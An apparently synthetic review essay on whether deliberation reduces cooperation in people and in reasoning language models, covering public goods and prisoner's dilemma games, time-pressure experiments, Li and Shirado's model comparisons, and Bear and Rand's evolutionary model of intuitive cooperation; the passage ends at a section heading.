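# Whether Deliberation Erodes Cooperation in People and in Reasoning Language Models

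## The games and the ways of changing how much thought goes into a choice

In economics and psychology, cooperation means giving something up so that others benefit. Researchers disagree about how thinking affects it. Some hold that people lean towards helping and that calculation makes them more selfish, while others hold that people lean towards looking after themselves and need thought to restrain that impulse. Horowitz and Michalaki, in *Social Heuristics Hypothesis*, recount that David Rand and colleagues reported in 2012 that people who decided quickly gave more to a common pot. Horowitz and Michalaki also describe how 21 research teams later repeated one of the experiments and found no such effect when they included participants who had not kept to the time limits. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, reported that language models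 built to reason before answering cooperate less than models that answer at once.

The work on people and the work on machines rely on the same few games.

### The public goods game

In a public goods game each member of a group holds a sum of money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the members, including those who put in nothing. With n players, a starting sum E, a multiplier m and contributions c₁ to cₙ, player i ends with

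payoff of player i = E − cᵢ + (m/n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

A player gets back m/n points for each point contributed, and the group as a whole gets m. When m is larger than 1 but smaller than n, contributing raises the group's total earnings but lowers the contributor's own.

Li and Shirado's version has four players with 100 points each and a pot that doubles, so each point given returns half a point to the giver and two points to the group. Players give everything or nothing. If all four give, the pot of 400 doubles to 800 and each player gets 200. If nobody gives, everyone stays at 100. If three give and one defects, the pot of 300 doubles to 600 and each player gets 150. The defector, whom economists call a free-rider, also keeps the original 100 and ends with 250.

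| Players who give | Each giver ends with | Each keeper ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | – | 800 |
| 3 | 150 | 250 | 700 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| 0 | – | 100 | 400 |

Whatever the others do, a player who switches from giving to keeping gains 50 points, and each of the other three loses 50. A player who cares only about their own points will therefore keep them, and four such players each end up with half as many points as four givers would.

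Many experiments with people let participants contribute any amount from nothing to the full starting sum. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) pooled 82 experiments and put their different designs on one scale, the percentage of the starting sum that a participant contributed. An all-or-nothing choice scores 100 or 0 on this scale.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game

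The prisoner's dilemma sets up the same conflict between two players. In Li and Shirado's version, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the partner, who receives double. If both give, each ends with 200 points, and if both keep, each ends with 100. If only one gives, the keeper ends with 300 and the giver with nothing. A player therefore earns 100 points more by keeping, whatever the partner does, but both players earn more if both give than if both keep.

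In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, has 100 points and chooses how many to give to a partner who has none. The gift isn't multiplied, so giving transfers points without creating any. Because the partner makes no decision, the dictator has no reason to withhold points for fear of being exploited, as a player might when several people contribute to a shared pot. Researchers therefore disagree about whether dictator giving counts as cooperation. Li and Shirado include it among their cooperation games, while Kvarven and colleagues exclude it and treat it as altruism, a related behaviour that intuition might affect differently.

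### Playing once and playing again

The selfish move in these games earns the most in a single anonymous encounter, but repetition can change that. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a probability δ that the same two players meet again, and that the partner gives until the other player keeps, then never gives again. A player who always gives earns 200 points a round, for an expected total of 200/(1 − δ). A player who keeps from the start earns 300 in the first round and 100 in every later round, for an expected total of 300 + 100δ/(1 − δ). Always giving earns at least as much when δ is one half or more. Reputation and punishment can have a similar effect, because they can reduce what a selfish player earns later.

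Rand (2016), in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, distinguished pure cooperation from strategic cooperation. Cooperation is pure when the choice has few or no future consequences, so that cooperating is not in the player's own interest, and strategic when cooperating can maximise the player's own payoff. The distinction matters for tests of deliberation because a player who thinks hard may find good selfish reasons to cooperate in a repeated game, while an anonymous one-shot game offers none.

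Li and Shirado's single-round games are neither clearly one-shot nor clearly repeated. Each model makes one decision, but the prompt describes future interaction as uncertain. They chose this wording to avoid end-of-game effects, the tendency of players to defect when they know that a round is the last. A player who might meet the same group again could give in the hope of a later return. The games therefore have the payoffs of an anonymous one-shot game but give the player different information. Kvarven and colleagues, who studied people, were stricter. They included only one-shot games in which everyone moves at the same time, so that neither past nor future moves could influence the choice.

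### Two kinds of thinking

Most experiments in this field start from a dual-process picture of the mind, in which intuition and deliberation are different kinds of mental work. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, call them Type 1 and Type 2 processing. Many writers say System 1 and System 2, but Evans and Stanovich dropped those names because they imply exactly two systems in the brain. Type 1 processing runs on its own and needs no working memory, the limited store in which a person holds information while using it. Type 2 processing requires working memory and supports hypothetical thinking, such as working out what would happen if the other three players kept their points.

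That definition does not include speed. Evans and Stanovich treat fast versus slow, unconscious versus conscious, and biased versus correct as differences that often accompany the two types but do not define them, and they call it a fallacy to assume that a fast answer must be a Type 1 answer. This matters because the best-known experiments on cooperation change how long people take to choose.

Their account, which they call default-interventionist, is that Type 1 processing supplies a first answer, which Type 2 processing may or may not change. Other theorists, including Sloman, think that the two types run side by side and compete. The default-interventionist account suggests a simple experiment. If researchers hinder Type 2 processing, more people should act on their first answer, and a rise in cooperation would mean that cooperation was the default.

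Some critics of this two-process account argue that a single rule-based process can explain both intuitive and deliberate judgements. Others argue that the features attributed to each process often fail to occur together. Evans and Stanovich accept this second observation but think it damages only theories that treat every feature as essential. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reviews later research that raises a different problem. In that research, people under time pressure or a mental load give only slightly fewer analytical answers, and most people who give an analytical answer after rethinking had already given it the first time. If the same holds for economic games, some players may see at once that keeping the money earns them more, and time pressure would not stop them from seeing it.

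### Changing how much people think

Experimenters cannot directly measure how much a participant deliberates, so they try to raise or lower it. Kvarven and colleagues sort the methods into four groups.

The most common way to change how much people deliberate is to set a time limit. Participants under time pressure must typically decide within 10 seconds, which should reduce deliberation, while those under time delay must take longer than that, which should allow more of it.

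Cognitive load limits mental capacity instead of time. Participants do a second task while they decide, such as remembering a string of characters or a pattern of dots. The task occupies working memory and should leave less of it for weighing the choice.

Depletion studies also give people a tiring task, but before the decision. In theory, people who have just exerted themselves mentally are less able to deliberate and fall back on intuition.

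Induction tries to change how participants approach the choice without changing the time or mental capacity they have for it. Some experimenters ask people to trust their intuition or follow their heart. Some have them recall an occasion when a gut feeling, or careful reasoning, turned out well. Others give the instructions in a foreign language. Appeals to emotion, known as emotion induction, fit this group less well because emotion and intuition are different. *Emotion Beyond Bias* notes that the more careful recent dual-process accounts no longer equate Type 1 with emotion and Type 2 with reason.

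Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, tested whether methods meant to make people rely more on intuition or reflection actually do so. They randomly assigned 3,667 adults in the United Kingdom to 18 conditions and gave everyone five problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10p, but the correct answer is 5p. People in the control groups solved an average of 2.24 of the five problems.

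A 10-second deadline lowered that score by 0.38 standard deviations, cognitive load by about 0.2, and an instruction to rely on emotion by 0.53. Recalling a successful intuition had no detectable effect. A forced wait of 10 or 20 seconds, an instruction to use reason, and recalling a well-reasoned decision were meant to increase deliberation, but none of them raised scores above those of the control groups. Isler and Yilmaz did not test depletion.

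Given these results, any difference between time pressure and time delay probably comes from the pressure, and the delayed group shows ordinary rather than extra thinking. Pressure also increased the number of answers that were neither correct nor tempting, so some of its effect is plain error. Participants met the 10-second limit on only 63% of the questions. These findings come from puzzles with a right answer, whereas a decision about giving to strangers has none, and Isler and Yilmaz leave open whether the methods work equally well on other tasks.

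### Changing how much a language model reasons

A large language model produces text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the text before it. When asked to choose between giving and keeping, the model can answer immediately or first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which then influence its choice. Li and Shirado varied the amount of this text in several ways, using models from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

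One way to vary how much a model deliberates is to ask for a set number of reasoning steps. Li and Shirado had OpenAI's GPT-4o fill in two fields, a list of steps and then a conclusion, and repeated the request until the list had the right number of steps. They treated that number as a rough measure of the amount of deliberation, not its quality. In one five-step run, GPT-4o stated the objective, considered the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, compared them, and finished by allowing for uncertainty and maximising self-interest, although the instructions had not set self-interest as the goal.

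In reflection, the researchers add the model's first answer to the conversation and ask it to answer again. The preprint of *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* gives the prompt as "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This prompts a second round of reasoning but also directs the model to consider outcomes, so a changed answer may not come from the extra reasoning alone.

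Some models have a thinking mode that the user can switch on or off. Li and Shirado tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B with it on and with it off, and gave Claude a thinking budget of 6,144 tokens (words or parts of words). This comparison is fairly clean because the model stays the same and the prompt does not have to change.

The remaining method compares two models. Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. A non-reasoning model answers directly by default. Li and Shirado paired OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They assume that the models in each pair have similar training data and architecture because each company released its two models close together, but they acknowledge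 that other differences may exist. If o1 gives less than GPT-4o, the cause could be o1's reasoning before it chooses or a lasting change from the additional training.

Li and Shirado liken a model's direct answer to human intuition and its chain of thought to human deliberation. But deadlines and memory tasks reduce how much people deliberate, whereas asking for a chain of thought adds steps to a model that might have written none. Experimenters also have far more control over the models. They can count a model's steps and reject a run with too few, but they cannot make a person who has to wait 10 seconds use that time to think about the game.

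The dispute over both people and models is about whether a player who stands to gain nothing by cooperating will cooperate less, more, or just as much when the amount of deliberation changes but the payoffs stay the same.

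## The case that intuition favours cooperation

The main argument that deliberation makes people less cooperative is the social heuristics hypothesis. The psychologists David Rand and Joshua Greene and the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak proposed its core idea in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012) to explain why people who chose quickly in their experiments gave more. Rand and other colleagues later generalised the idea.

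The hypothesis starts from the premise that in everyday life people mostly deal with colleagues, neighbours and friends they will meet again. Anyone they treat badly may remember it, tell others or retaliate. Helping therefore tends to benefit the helper in the long run, just as always giving benefits a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when another round is likely enough.

Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, argue that people internalise behaviour that usually succeeds as norms, their own sense of how one ought to act. On this account, the norms work through intuition. A person comes to help by default, following a heuristic rather than working out each time what the help will bring.

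People carry their default of cooperating into situations where it doesn't benefit them. Someone who plays a single anonymous round with strangers in a laboratory has probably never faced anything like it, and their first impulse is to treat it as an ordinary encounter. If they stop to think, they may notice that nobody can return the favour or punish a refusal, and that they would earn more by keeping the money.

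This last step needs an assumption about motives, because a player who cares about what the others earn may see that giving is costly and give anyway. The hypothesis therefore predicts that deliberation lowers giving on average, though some people may think hard and remain generous.

### Habit rather than natural goodness

The hypothesis attributes the cooperative impulse to experience rather than to natural goodness. It holds that deliberation moves people towards whichever choice benefits them most in the situation at hand, so its effect depends on both their habits and the game.

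| | Player with a habit of cooperating | Player with a habit of keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation costs the player, as in an anonymous one-shot game | Deliberation lowers cooperation | Little effect |
| Cooperation pays the player, as it can in a repeated game | Little effect | Deliberation raises cooperation |

If people were simply good by nature, there would be no particular reason for the effect of deliberation to disappear among those who have learned to expect selfishness. The hypothesis also predicts that deliberation reduces pure cooperation but leaves strategic cooperation unchanged or even increases it.

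*Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* tests this second prediction by comparing time pressure with time delay in public goods games. Time pressure increased contributions when contributing cost the individual money, but only among participants who were both new to such experiments and trusting of other people. It had no effect when the multiplier was larger than the number of players, so that contributing earned the most for the individual as well as for the group.

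The result fits the hypothesis, but it relies partly on participants' self-reports. Participants were not randomly assigned to be trusting or inexperienced, and the trust question was about people in general, so the answers may poorly predict how much a person trusts particular partners.

### The ten studies of 2012

Rand, Greene and Nowak first tested whether decision time correlated with cooperation. They recruited 212 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each 40 US cents to use in a four-person public goods game in which contributions to the pot were doubled. The faster half contributed more than the slower half, and contributions fell as decision times grew.

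The next four studies used data from the group's earlier laboratory experiments with students. The software had recorded how long each choice took, but the researchers had not analysed those times. One was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with 48 players. Two were repeated prisoner's dilemmas, one with 278 players whose moves sometimes went wrong by chance, and one with 104 players, some of whom could pay to punish a partner. The last was a repeated public goods game with 192 players, some of whom could reward or punish one another. Rand, Greene and Nowak looked only at the first round of each session, to capture the habits people brought with them, and again found that faster players cooperated more.

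Three of those four experiments used repeated games, in which cooperating can be a good selfish strategy. The social heuristics hypothesis does not predict that thinking reduces cooperation when cooperating is in a player's own interest, so these data support it less clearly than the one-shot games do. A correlation also does not show why some people took longer to decide. Someone torn between two options may be slow without being more reflective than someone who finds the choice easy.

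For the sixth study, the researchers therefore controlled the timing. They randomly assigned 680 more Mechanical Turk participants to play the same 40-cent game under time pressure or time delay. The first group had to choose within 10 seconds. The researchers made the second group wait at least 10 seconds and also told them to consider the decision carefully. The group under time pressure contributed more.

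Rand, Greene and Nowak also compared both groups with the 212 people from the first study, who had no time limit or forced delay. People under time pressure gave more than those 212, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and people in the delay group gave less. The lower giving after a delay is surprising, since neither a forced wait nor an instruction to use reason improved scores in Isler and Yilmaz's later tests. But people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so this comparison cannot reliably show whether pressure raised giving or delay lowered it.

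The seventh study repeated the timing experiment in a laboratory, with 211 college students from the Boston area and stakes ten times as high. Students under time pressure again contributed more than students who had to wait. The researchers also asked the students what they expected others in their group to do and found no significant difference between the two conditions. This is evidence against the idea that time pressure raised contributions by making people more optimistic about others.

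Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, point out that many participants in the pivotal studies missed the time limits, and that the evidence favours intuitive cooperation only if researchers exclude those participants. FORRT's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to replicate the 2012 work, all recorded as failures.

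The eighth study tried to change how much people trusted their intuition, rather than the timing of their decisions. Before reading the rules of the game, 343 Mechanical Turk participants wrote a paragraph about a past decision. The researchers asked some to describe a time when intuition had worked out well or careful reasoning had worked out badly, in order to favour intuition. They asked the others for the reverse, to favour reflection. Participants in the group meant to favour intuition contributed more.

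This experiment avoids the problem of missed deadlines, but its result is evidence about intuition only if the writing task changed how people thought. Similar recall tasks had no detectable effect in Isler and Yilmaz's tests. Those tests used puzzles and did not include memories of failure, so they do not rule out an effect on giving, but they make it less certain that the people who gave more were deliberating less.

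### Experience and trust

The last two of the 2012 studies tested who shows the effect. If people learn cooperative habits in daily life, experience with laboratory games should weaken those habits, because keeping the money earns more in those games. Rand, Greene and Nowak repeated the writing task with 256 participants and asked whether they had taken part in similar experiments. The prompts that favoured intuition increased giving only among participants who had not.

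In the tenth study, 341 people played the public goods game with no time constraints and described the people they dealt with in daily life. Faster decisions were associated with higher contributions only among participants who said those people were mostly cooperative. This fits the idea that the default depends on what has worked in the past, since a habit of helping brings little benefit among people who never return a favour. But this is again a correlation, and people who describe others as cooperative may differ from those who don't in many other ways.

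Rand, Peysakhovich, Kraft-Todd and colleagues returned to the question of experience with much more data in *Social heuristics shape intuitive cooperation* (2014). They combined every time-pressure experiment on cooperation that they had run over two years, 15 studies with 6,910 decisions, and added a new one. Including all their studies reduced the risk of counting only the successes. Time pressure increased cooperation on average, but its effect varied considerably, and participants' previous experience of one-shot experiments explained part of the variation.

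Experience could therefore explain why the effect is harder to find among people who regularly take part in research. But if researchers can cite participants' experience after the fact to explain any failure to find the effect, the hypothesis becomes difficult to refute. The argument is stronger when they measure or change experience and state in advance what they expect.

Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, tested whether people under time pressure are inclined to cooperate or are simply following a social norm suggested by the wording of the game. When they described a public goods game as a competition, time pressure increased cooperation, which is hard to explain as obedience to a cooperative norm. With the standard wording, however, time pressure had no such effect. Cone and Rand suggest that the competitive wording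 made a familiar game seem unfamiliar, so people returned to their everyday habit of cooperating. That would fit the hypothesis, but the standard wording had produced the original effect in 2012.

A more direct approach is to give people the relevant experience. *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?* describes an experiment in which participants came to a laboratory twice and did the same tasks each time. They decided whether to share unexpected sums of money with anonymous strangers, then privately chose how much of their earnings to give to charity. Generosity brought them neither money nor a better reputation. The resulting paper, "Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation", states the finding in its title. Because the same people made both sets of choices, the design avoids comparing experienced participants with a different group of newcomers.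 However, people might also give less on a second visit because they feel they have already done their share.

### Carrying a habit from one game to the next

In 2012, Peysakhovich and Rand tried to create the habits in a Harvard laboratory. They had 96 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners for less than 20 minutes. They randomly assigned each of six sessions to an environment where cooperation was profitable or to one where it wasn't.

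| | Environment that rewards cooperation | Environment that rewards defection |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 units each | 4 units each |
| Both defect | 1 unit each | 1 unit each |
| One defects, one cooperates | 5 for the defector, 0 for the other | 6 for the defector, 0 for the other |
| Chance of another round with the same partner | 7/8 | 1/8 |

The difference in incentives is large. Suppose a partner cooperates until the other player defects and then never cooperates again. In the first environment, a player who defects gains 1 unit immediately but loses 3 units in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the chance of another round. With δ at 7/8, the expected loss is 3 × 7 = 21 units. In the second environment, the immediate gain is 2 units and the expected loss is 3 × 1/7, or about 0.43. As intended, most players in the first environment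 learned to cooperate, while most in the second learned to defect.

Cooperators also earn more, and being richer might make them more generous afterwards. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore gave players in the second environment a larger sum at the start. Players from the cooperative environment finished the first part slightly poorer, averaging 206 units against 231 for the others, so greater wealth cannot explain any extra generosity.

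All the participants then played four anonymous one-shot games, with no feedback between games: a public goods game, a dictator game, a trust game and an ultimatum game. In the trust game, one player could send 50 units to another, the experimenter tripled them, and the recipient decided how much to return. In the ultimatum game, one player proposed how to divide 100 units, and the other could accept or reject the offer. If the offer was rejected, both players got nothing.

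People from the cooperative environment transferred more overall. In the dictator game they gave 22.7% of their money, compared with 9.5% for people from the other environment. As recipients in the trust game, they returned 33.7% of the tripled sum, compared with 22.1%. The difference was smaller for offers in the ultimatum game, and it was not statistically significant on its own for the initial decision to trust.

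The difference in dictator game giving can't be explained more simply by expectations about what the recipient would do next, because the recipient makes no decision. Expectations did differ in the trust game, where people from the cooperative environment expected 48 units back and the others expected 33. Dictators might still have wanted to reward a recipient they imagined to be generous, so Peysakhovich and Rand ran an online version with 237 Americans, who knew that the recipient had not played the earlier games. Participants gave 27.4% after the cooperative environment and 16.5% after the other. This result also strengthens the evidence from the laboratory experiment, which had only six sessions, because people in the same session influence one another's behaviour.

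To test whether the habit carried over through intuition, Peysakhovich and Rand gave the laboratory participants a cognitive reflection test, which consists of three short mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers. The earlier environment had less effect on people who gave more correct answers. Among the 65 participants who made at least one mistake, those from the cooperative environment were significantly more generous, but the difference was not significant among the 31 who made none.

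The hypothesis predicts this pattern if reflective people adjust to the new game while others follow the habit they have just acquired. But Peysakhovich and Rand did not change how much anyone deliberated, and good scores may partly reflect mathematical skill. They addressed the second concern by counting only the tempting wrong answers, and found a similar pattern. Still, the experiment gives stronger evidence that people carry behaviour from one game to another than that deliberation stops them from doing so.

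In a second experiment, with 122 people, the researchers tested whether participants had acquired a norm they would also enforce. After playing in one of the two environments, participants could spend their own money to reduce the earnings of someone who had treated a third person selfishly. Those from the cooperative environment punished selfishness more. As in the first experiment, the effect was significant among people who relied on intuition in the reflection test but not among those who answered every problem correctly. In surveys after the games, people from the cooperative environment also agreed more strongly that most people can be trusted.

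Peysakhovich and Rand had no group that skipped the first part, so they cannot tell whether the cooperative environment made people more generous, the other made them less generous, or both. The hypothesis implies that untrained people should resemble the group from the cooperative environment if they live in a country with strong institutions, such as the United States, and the other group if they live in a country with weak institutions, where cooperating is less likely to benefit them.

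The new habits may also fade quickly. Peysakhovich and Rand cite experiments by Duffy and Ochs (2009) and by Fréchette and Yuksel (2013) in which players moved from repeated games that supported cooperation to games that did not. Cooperation dropped sharply but started somewhat higher than where it later settled, as if the earlier habit took a little time to wear off. Peysakhovich and Rand argue that daily life constantly renews such habits, whereas their laboratory treatment lasted only minutes.

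Response times also hint at who has these habits. In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, most participants paused for longer when they began a new set of games. Those who had given money in a dictator game did not slow down when they moved to games likely to last many rounds, but they did when cooperation was no longer a stable strategy. Generous people may therefore be ready to cooperate as soon as conditions are favourable, although the experiment was not designed to study response times.

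## An evolutionary model of intuitive cooperation

The social heuristics hypothesis leaves open when a habit of helping would survive. If people carry the habit into encounters where it earns them nothing, people without it should do better there, and the habit might die out. In *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, Bear and Rand (2016) built a mathematical model to find which combination of habit and deliberation spreads in a population where strategies that earn more become more common.

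### How the model works

Agents meet in pairs and either cooperate or defect. An agent that cooperates loses c and its partner gains b, where b is larger than c. The game is repeated with probability p and is otherwise one-shot.

| | One-shot game | Repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | b − c each | b − c each |
| One cooperates, one defects | −c for the cooperator, b for the defector | 0 each |
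| Both defect | 0 each | 0 each |

The repeated game represents an endless series of rounds, and its payoffs are averages per round. A cooperator plays tit-for-tat, which means it helps in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Against a defector, it loses c in the first round and then stops helping, so the loss averages to zero over endless rounds. The one-shot game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, while in the repeated game it's best to do the same as the partner.

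Agents don't know which game they are in unless they deliberate, which has a cost d. An agent that acts on intuition avoids this cost but responds in the same way to both games. An agent that deliberates can choose a different response for each. The cost represents time, attention and missed opportunities, and it varies from one encounter to the next. Bear and Rand assumed that every value between 0 and some maximum D was equally likely.

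A strategy therefore has four parts: what the agent does by intuition, what it does after thinking in a one-shot game, what it does after thinking in a repeated game, and a threshold T, the highest cost of thinking it will accept. The agent thinks whenever d is at most T, which happens in a fraction T/D of its encounters.

### When thinking is worth the cost

Suppose an agent cooperates by intuition and meets others that do the same. In a repeated game, thinking would only confirm that it should cooperate, so it gains nothing. In a one-shot game, thinking lets it defect and save c. The saving is the same whatever the partner does, since the agent gets b instead of b − c from a cooperator and 0 instead of −c from a defector. Before it thinks, the agent knows only that the game is one-shot with probability 1 − p, so

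expected gain from thinking = p × 0 + (1 − p) × c = c(1 − p)

The agent should think when the cost of thinking is below the threshold T = c(1 − p) and act on intuition when it is above. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) gives the same threshold when it restates the model. The threshold doesn't depend on the benefit b, because an agent's own thinking changes what it pays but not what it receives.

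With b = 4, c = 1 and D = 1, the values Bear and colleagues use in their figures, the threshold implies the following behaviour.

| Probability that a game is repeated (p) | Threshold (T) | Encounters in which the agent thinks | Cooperation in repeated games | Cooperation in one-shot games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 100% | 90% |

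An agent that rarely meets a one-shot game rarely checks for one, and so it usually cooperates even when it has nothing to gain.

Thinking benefits the agent that does it but lowers the population's average payoff. At p = 0.6, an agent saves 1 unit by defecting in the 16% of encounters that are one-shot and in which it thinks, or 0.16 units per encounter. Thinking uses an average of 0.08 units, leaving a net gain of 0.08. But its partner thinks just as often, so the agent loses 0.16 × 4 = 0.64 units to the partner's defections. Each agent therefore averages 2.44 units per encounter, compared with 3 if all agents cooperated without ever thinking. Thinking spreads anyway, because any single agent that gives it up does worse than the others.

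### When cooperation becomes the default

An agent's best default depends on which mistake costs more. If it cooperates without thinking, it wastes c in one-shot games, an average loss of (1 − p)c. If it defects without thinking, it misses b − c in repeated games with a cooperative partner, an average loss of p(b − c). Cooperating is the better default when

p(b − c) > (1 − p)c, which simplifies to p > c/b

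Bear and colleagues give this condition for dual-process cooperators, their term for agents that cooperate by intuition but sometimes defect after deliberating. When it holds, a population of these agents is stable because no agent can do better by switching strategies. With b = 4 and c = 1, p must exceed 0.25.

A population in which everyone defects without thinking is stable at every value of p, because a lone cooperator has nobody to cooperate with. Showing that intuitive cooperation is stable therefore isn't enough to show that it will evolve. Bear and colleagues judge which of the two strategies selection favours by which earns more when each makes up half the population. At p = 0.6, dual-process cooperators would average 1.06 units and intuitive defectors 0.48. With these values of b, c and D, the averages are equal when p² + 3p − 1 = 0, or p ≈ 0.303, which agrees with the switch they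 report at about 0.3. When p is between 0.25 and 0.30, cooperation can persist once it is common, but selection favours defection.

### Why thinking only undermines cooperation

Bear and Rand concluded that evolution never favours agents whose deliberation makes them more cooperative. This rules out the dual-process defector, which defects by intuition but cooperates when it deliberates and finds that the game is repeated. Such an agent seems sensible because it cooperates only when cooperation could benefit it.

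But thinking benefits the agent only if its partner has also thought. A partner that acts on intuition defects, so the agent gains nothing from discovering that the game is repeated. When partners think in a fraction q of encounters, thinking is worth p(b − c)q. At p = 0.2, with the same b, c and D, that is 0.6q. If partners think half the time, thinking is worth 0.3, so an agent should think in only 30% of encounters. Once everyone does that, thinking is worth 0.18, so an agent should think in only 18%. Each agent does best by thinking less than the others, until nobody thinks at all, which Bear and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

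A dual-process cooperator doesn't face this problem, because thinking saves it c in a one-shot game whether or not its partner has thought. So in Bear and Rand's model, the only thinking that survives selection is thinking that turns cooperation into defection.

### What happens when the costs of thinking cluster

The race to the bottom depends on how the costs of thinking are distributed. In *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation*, Jagau and van Veelen (2017) allowed distributions other than Bear and Rand's even spread and found that dual-process defectors can also evolve. In a seminar summary of the work (Tinbergen Institute, *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam*, 2016), Jagau specifies hump-shaped distributions, such as the normal distribution, in which most costs lie close to a typical value.

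An example with invented costs shows why this matters. As before, p = 0.2, b = 4 and c = 1, but thinking now costs less than 0.1 in 10% of encounters, between 0.1 and 0.3 in 80%, and between 0.3 and 1 in the remaining 10%, with costs spread evenly within each band. If partners think half the time, thinking is again worth 0.3. But thinking now costs less than 0.3 in 90% of encounters, so an agent should think more often than its partners do.

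| How often agents think | Costs spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Costs mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After one adjustment | 30% | 90% |
| After two adjustments | 18% | 93% |
| In the end | 0% | 94% |

These thinking agents also earn more than intuitive defectors when the two are equally common, which is the test Bear and colleagues use to decide which strategy selection favours. But if partners initially think in fewer than about 21% of encounters, thinking dies out here as well.

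Real costs of thinking could easily cluster in this way, since many everyday decisions take similar effort. None of these papers measures those costs. Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, accept that the even spread was a simplifying assumption and that other distributions allow dual-process defectors to succeed. Bear and Rand's conclusion that thinking can only undermine cooperation therefore depends on their assumption about how costs are distributed.

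Even so, dual-process defectors don't cooperate in one-shot games, with or without thinking. In the illustration, they cooperate in 94% of repeated games. Thinking makes them better at strategic cooperation but doesn't affect pure cooperation. Time pressure would therefore increase giving in an anonymous one-shot game if people were dual-process cooperators, but would have no effect if they were dual-process defectors.

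Jagau and van Veelen changed two other features of the model. They let players respond to events within a repeated game, so a player can wait instead of deliberating and learn that the game is repeated by meeting the same partner for another round. They also let players see whether their partner deliberates. A player may then choose not to deliberate, because a partner who sees no calculation has less reason to expect defection. They call this strategic ignorance. It widens the range of conditions in which full cooperation is possible, and it gives players another reason to cooperate without thinking, besides saving effort.

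### Imperfect thinking and better intuition

Bear and Rand also assumed that intuition cannot distinguish between types of game and that deliberation always identifies the type correctly. Bear and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in 2017.

An agent that cooperates by default gains less from deliberating if deliberation is sometimes wrong. The agent may mistake a one-shot game for a repeated one and miss the saving, or mistake a repeated game for a one-shot one and lose b − c. The loss from the second mistake grows with b. If deliberation is right 90% of the time and p = 0.6, the threshold in the earlier example falls from 0.4 to about 0.18, and cooperation in one-shot games rises from 60% to about 84%. If p exceeds 0.75 in this example, the agent does best by always cooperating without deliberating.

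The benefit b now affects behaviour as well. The more valuable cooperation is, the more an agent stands to lose if deliberation leads it to defect wrongly, so it deliberates less and cooperates more in one-shot games. Bear and colleagues say this fits experiments in which people cooperate more when the benefit to others is larger. The original model predicts no such effect among dual-process cooperators.

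Bear and colleagues write that deliberation never reduces cooperation in repeated games, but an agent that mistakes a repeated game for a one-shot game will defect. In the example, this happens in about 2% of repeated games.

The model's results change more when intuition is better informed. Suppose an agent can often tell without effort whether it will meet someone again, perhaps from an accent or a familiar face. If these impressions are accurate enough, selection can favour an agent that intuitively defects when a game looks one-shot and cooperates when it looks repeated. It deliberates to correct either impression when it is wrong. For this agent, which Bear and colleagues call a dual-process attender, deliberation reduces cooperation in one-shot games but increases it in repeated ones.

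Attenders avoid the race to the bottom because their partners often cooperate without thinking, so an agent can benefit from discovering that a game is repeated even when its partner hasn't thought. When p is high, however, selection still favours agents that ignore their impressions and cooperate with everyone by default, because an agent loses more by missing a chance to cooperate than by cooperating for nothing in return. Bear and colleagues expect the same default in most laboratory games, where players meet anonymously through a computer and have few cues to guide their intuition.

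Deliberation does not increase cooperation in a one-shot game in any of these versions. This follows almost directly from how the model defines deliberation. An agent that deliberates learns which choice earns it more, and in a one-shot game that is always defection.

### Whether the model has room for altruists

Myrseth and Wollbrant, in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, object to this feature. They argue that many people help because they feel sympathy or enjoy giving, and would do so even when they know they will get nothing in return. In the model, such an agent loses c in every one-shot game and dies out. They conclude that the model cannot show whether human cooperation is intuitive, because it excludes one of the main reasons people cooperate.

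In their *Reply to Myrseth and Wollbrant* (2016), Bear and Rand call this claim false. They define altruism as cooperating even in one-shot games, which dual-process cooperators do whenever they act on intuition. By this definition the model contains altruism, and in the example with p = 0.6 it occurs in 60% of one-shot games. But Myrseth and Wollbrant are right that no agent survives by knowingly giving up payoff to help a stranger. The verbal hypothesis allows for people who remain generous after thinking hard, but the model does not. An experiment in which reflective people kept giving in one-shot games would therefore count against the model more than against the hypothesis.

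### How far the results depend on the setting

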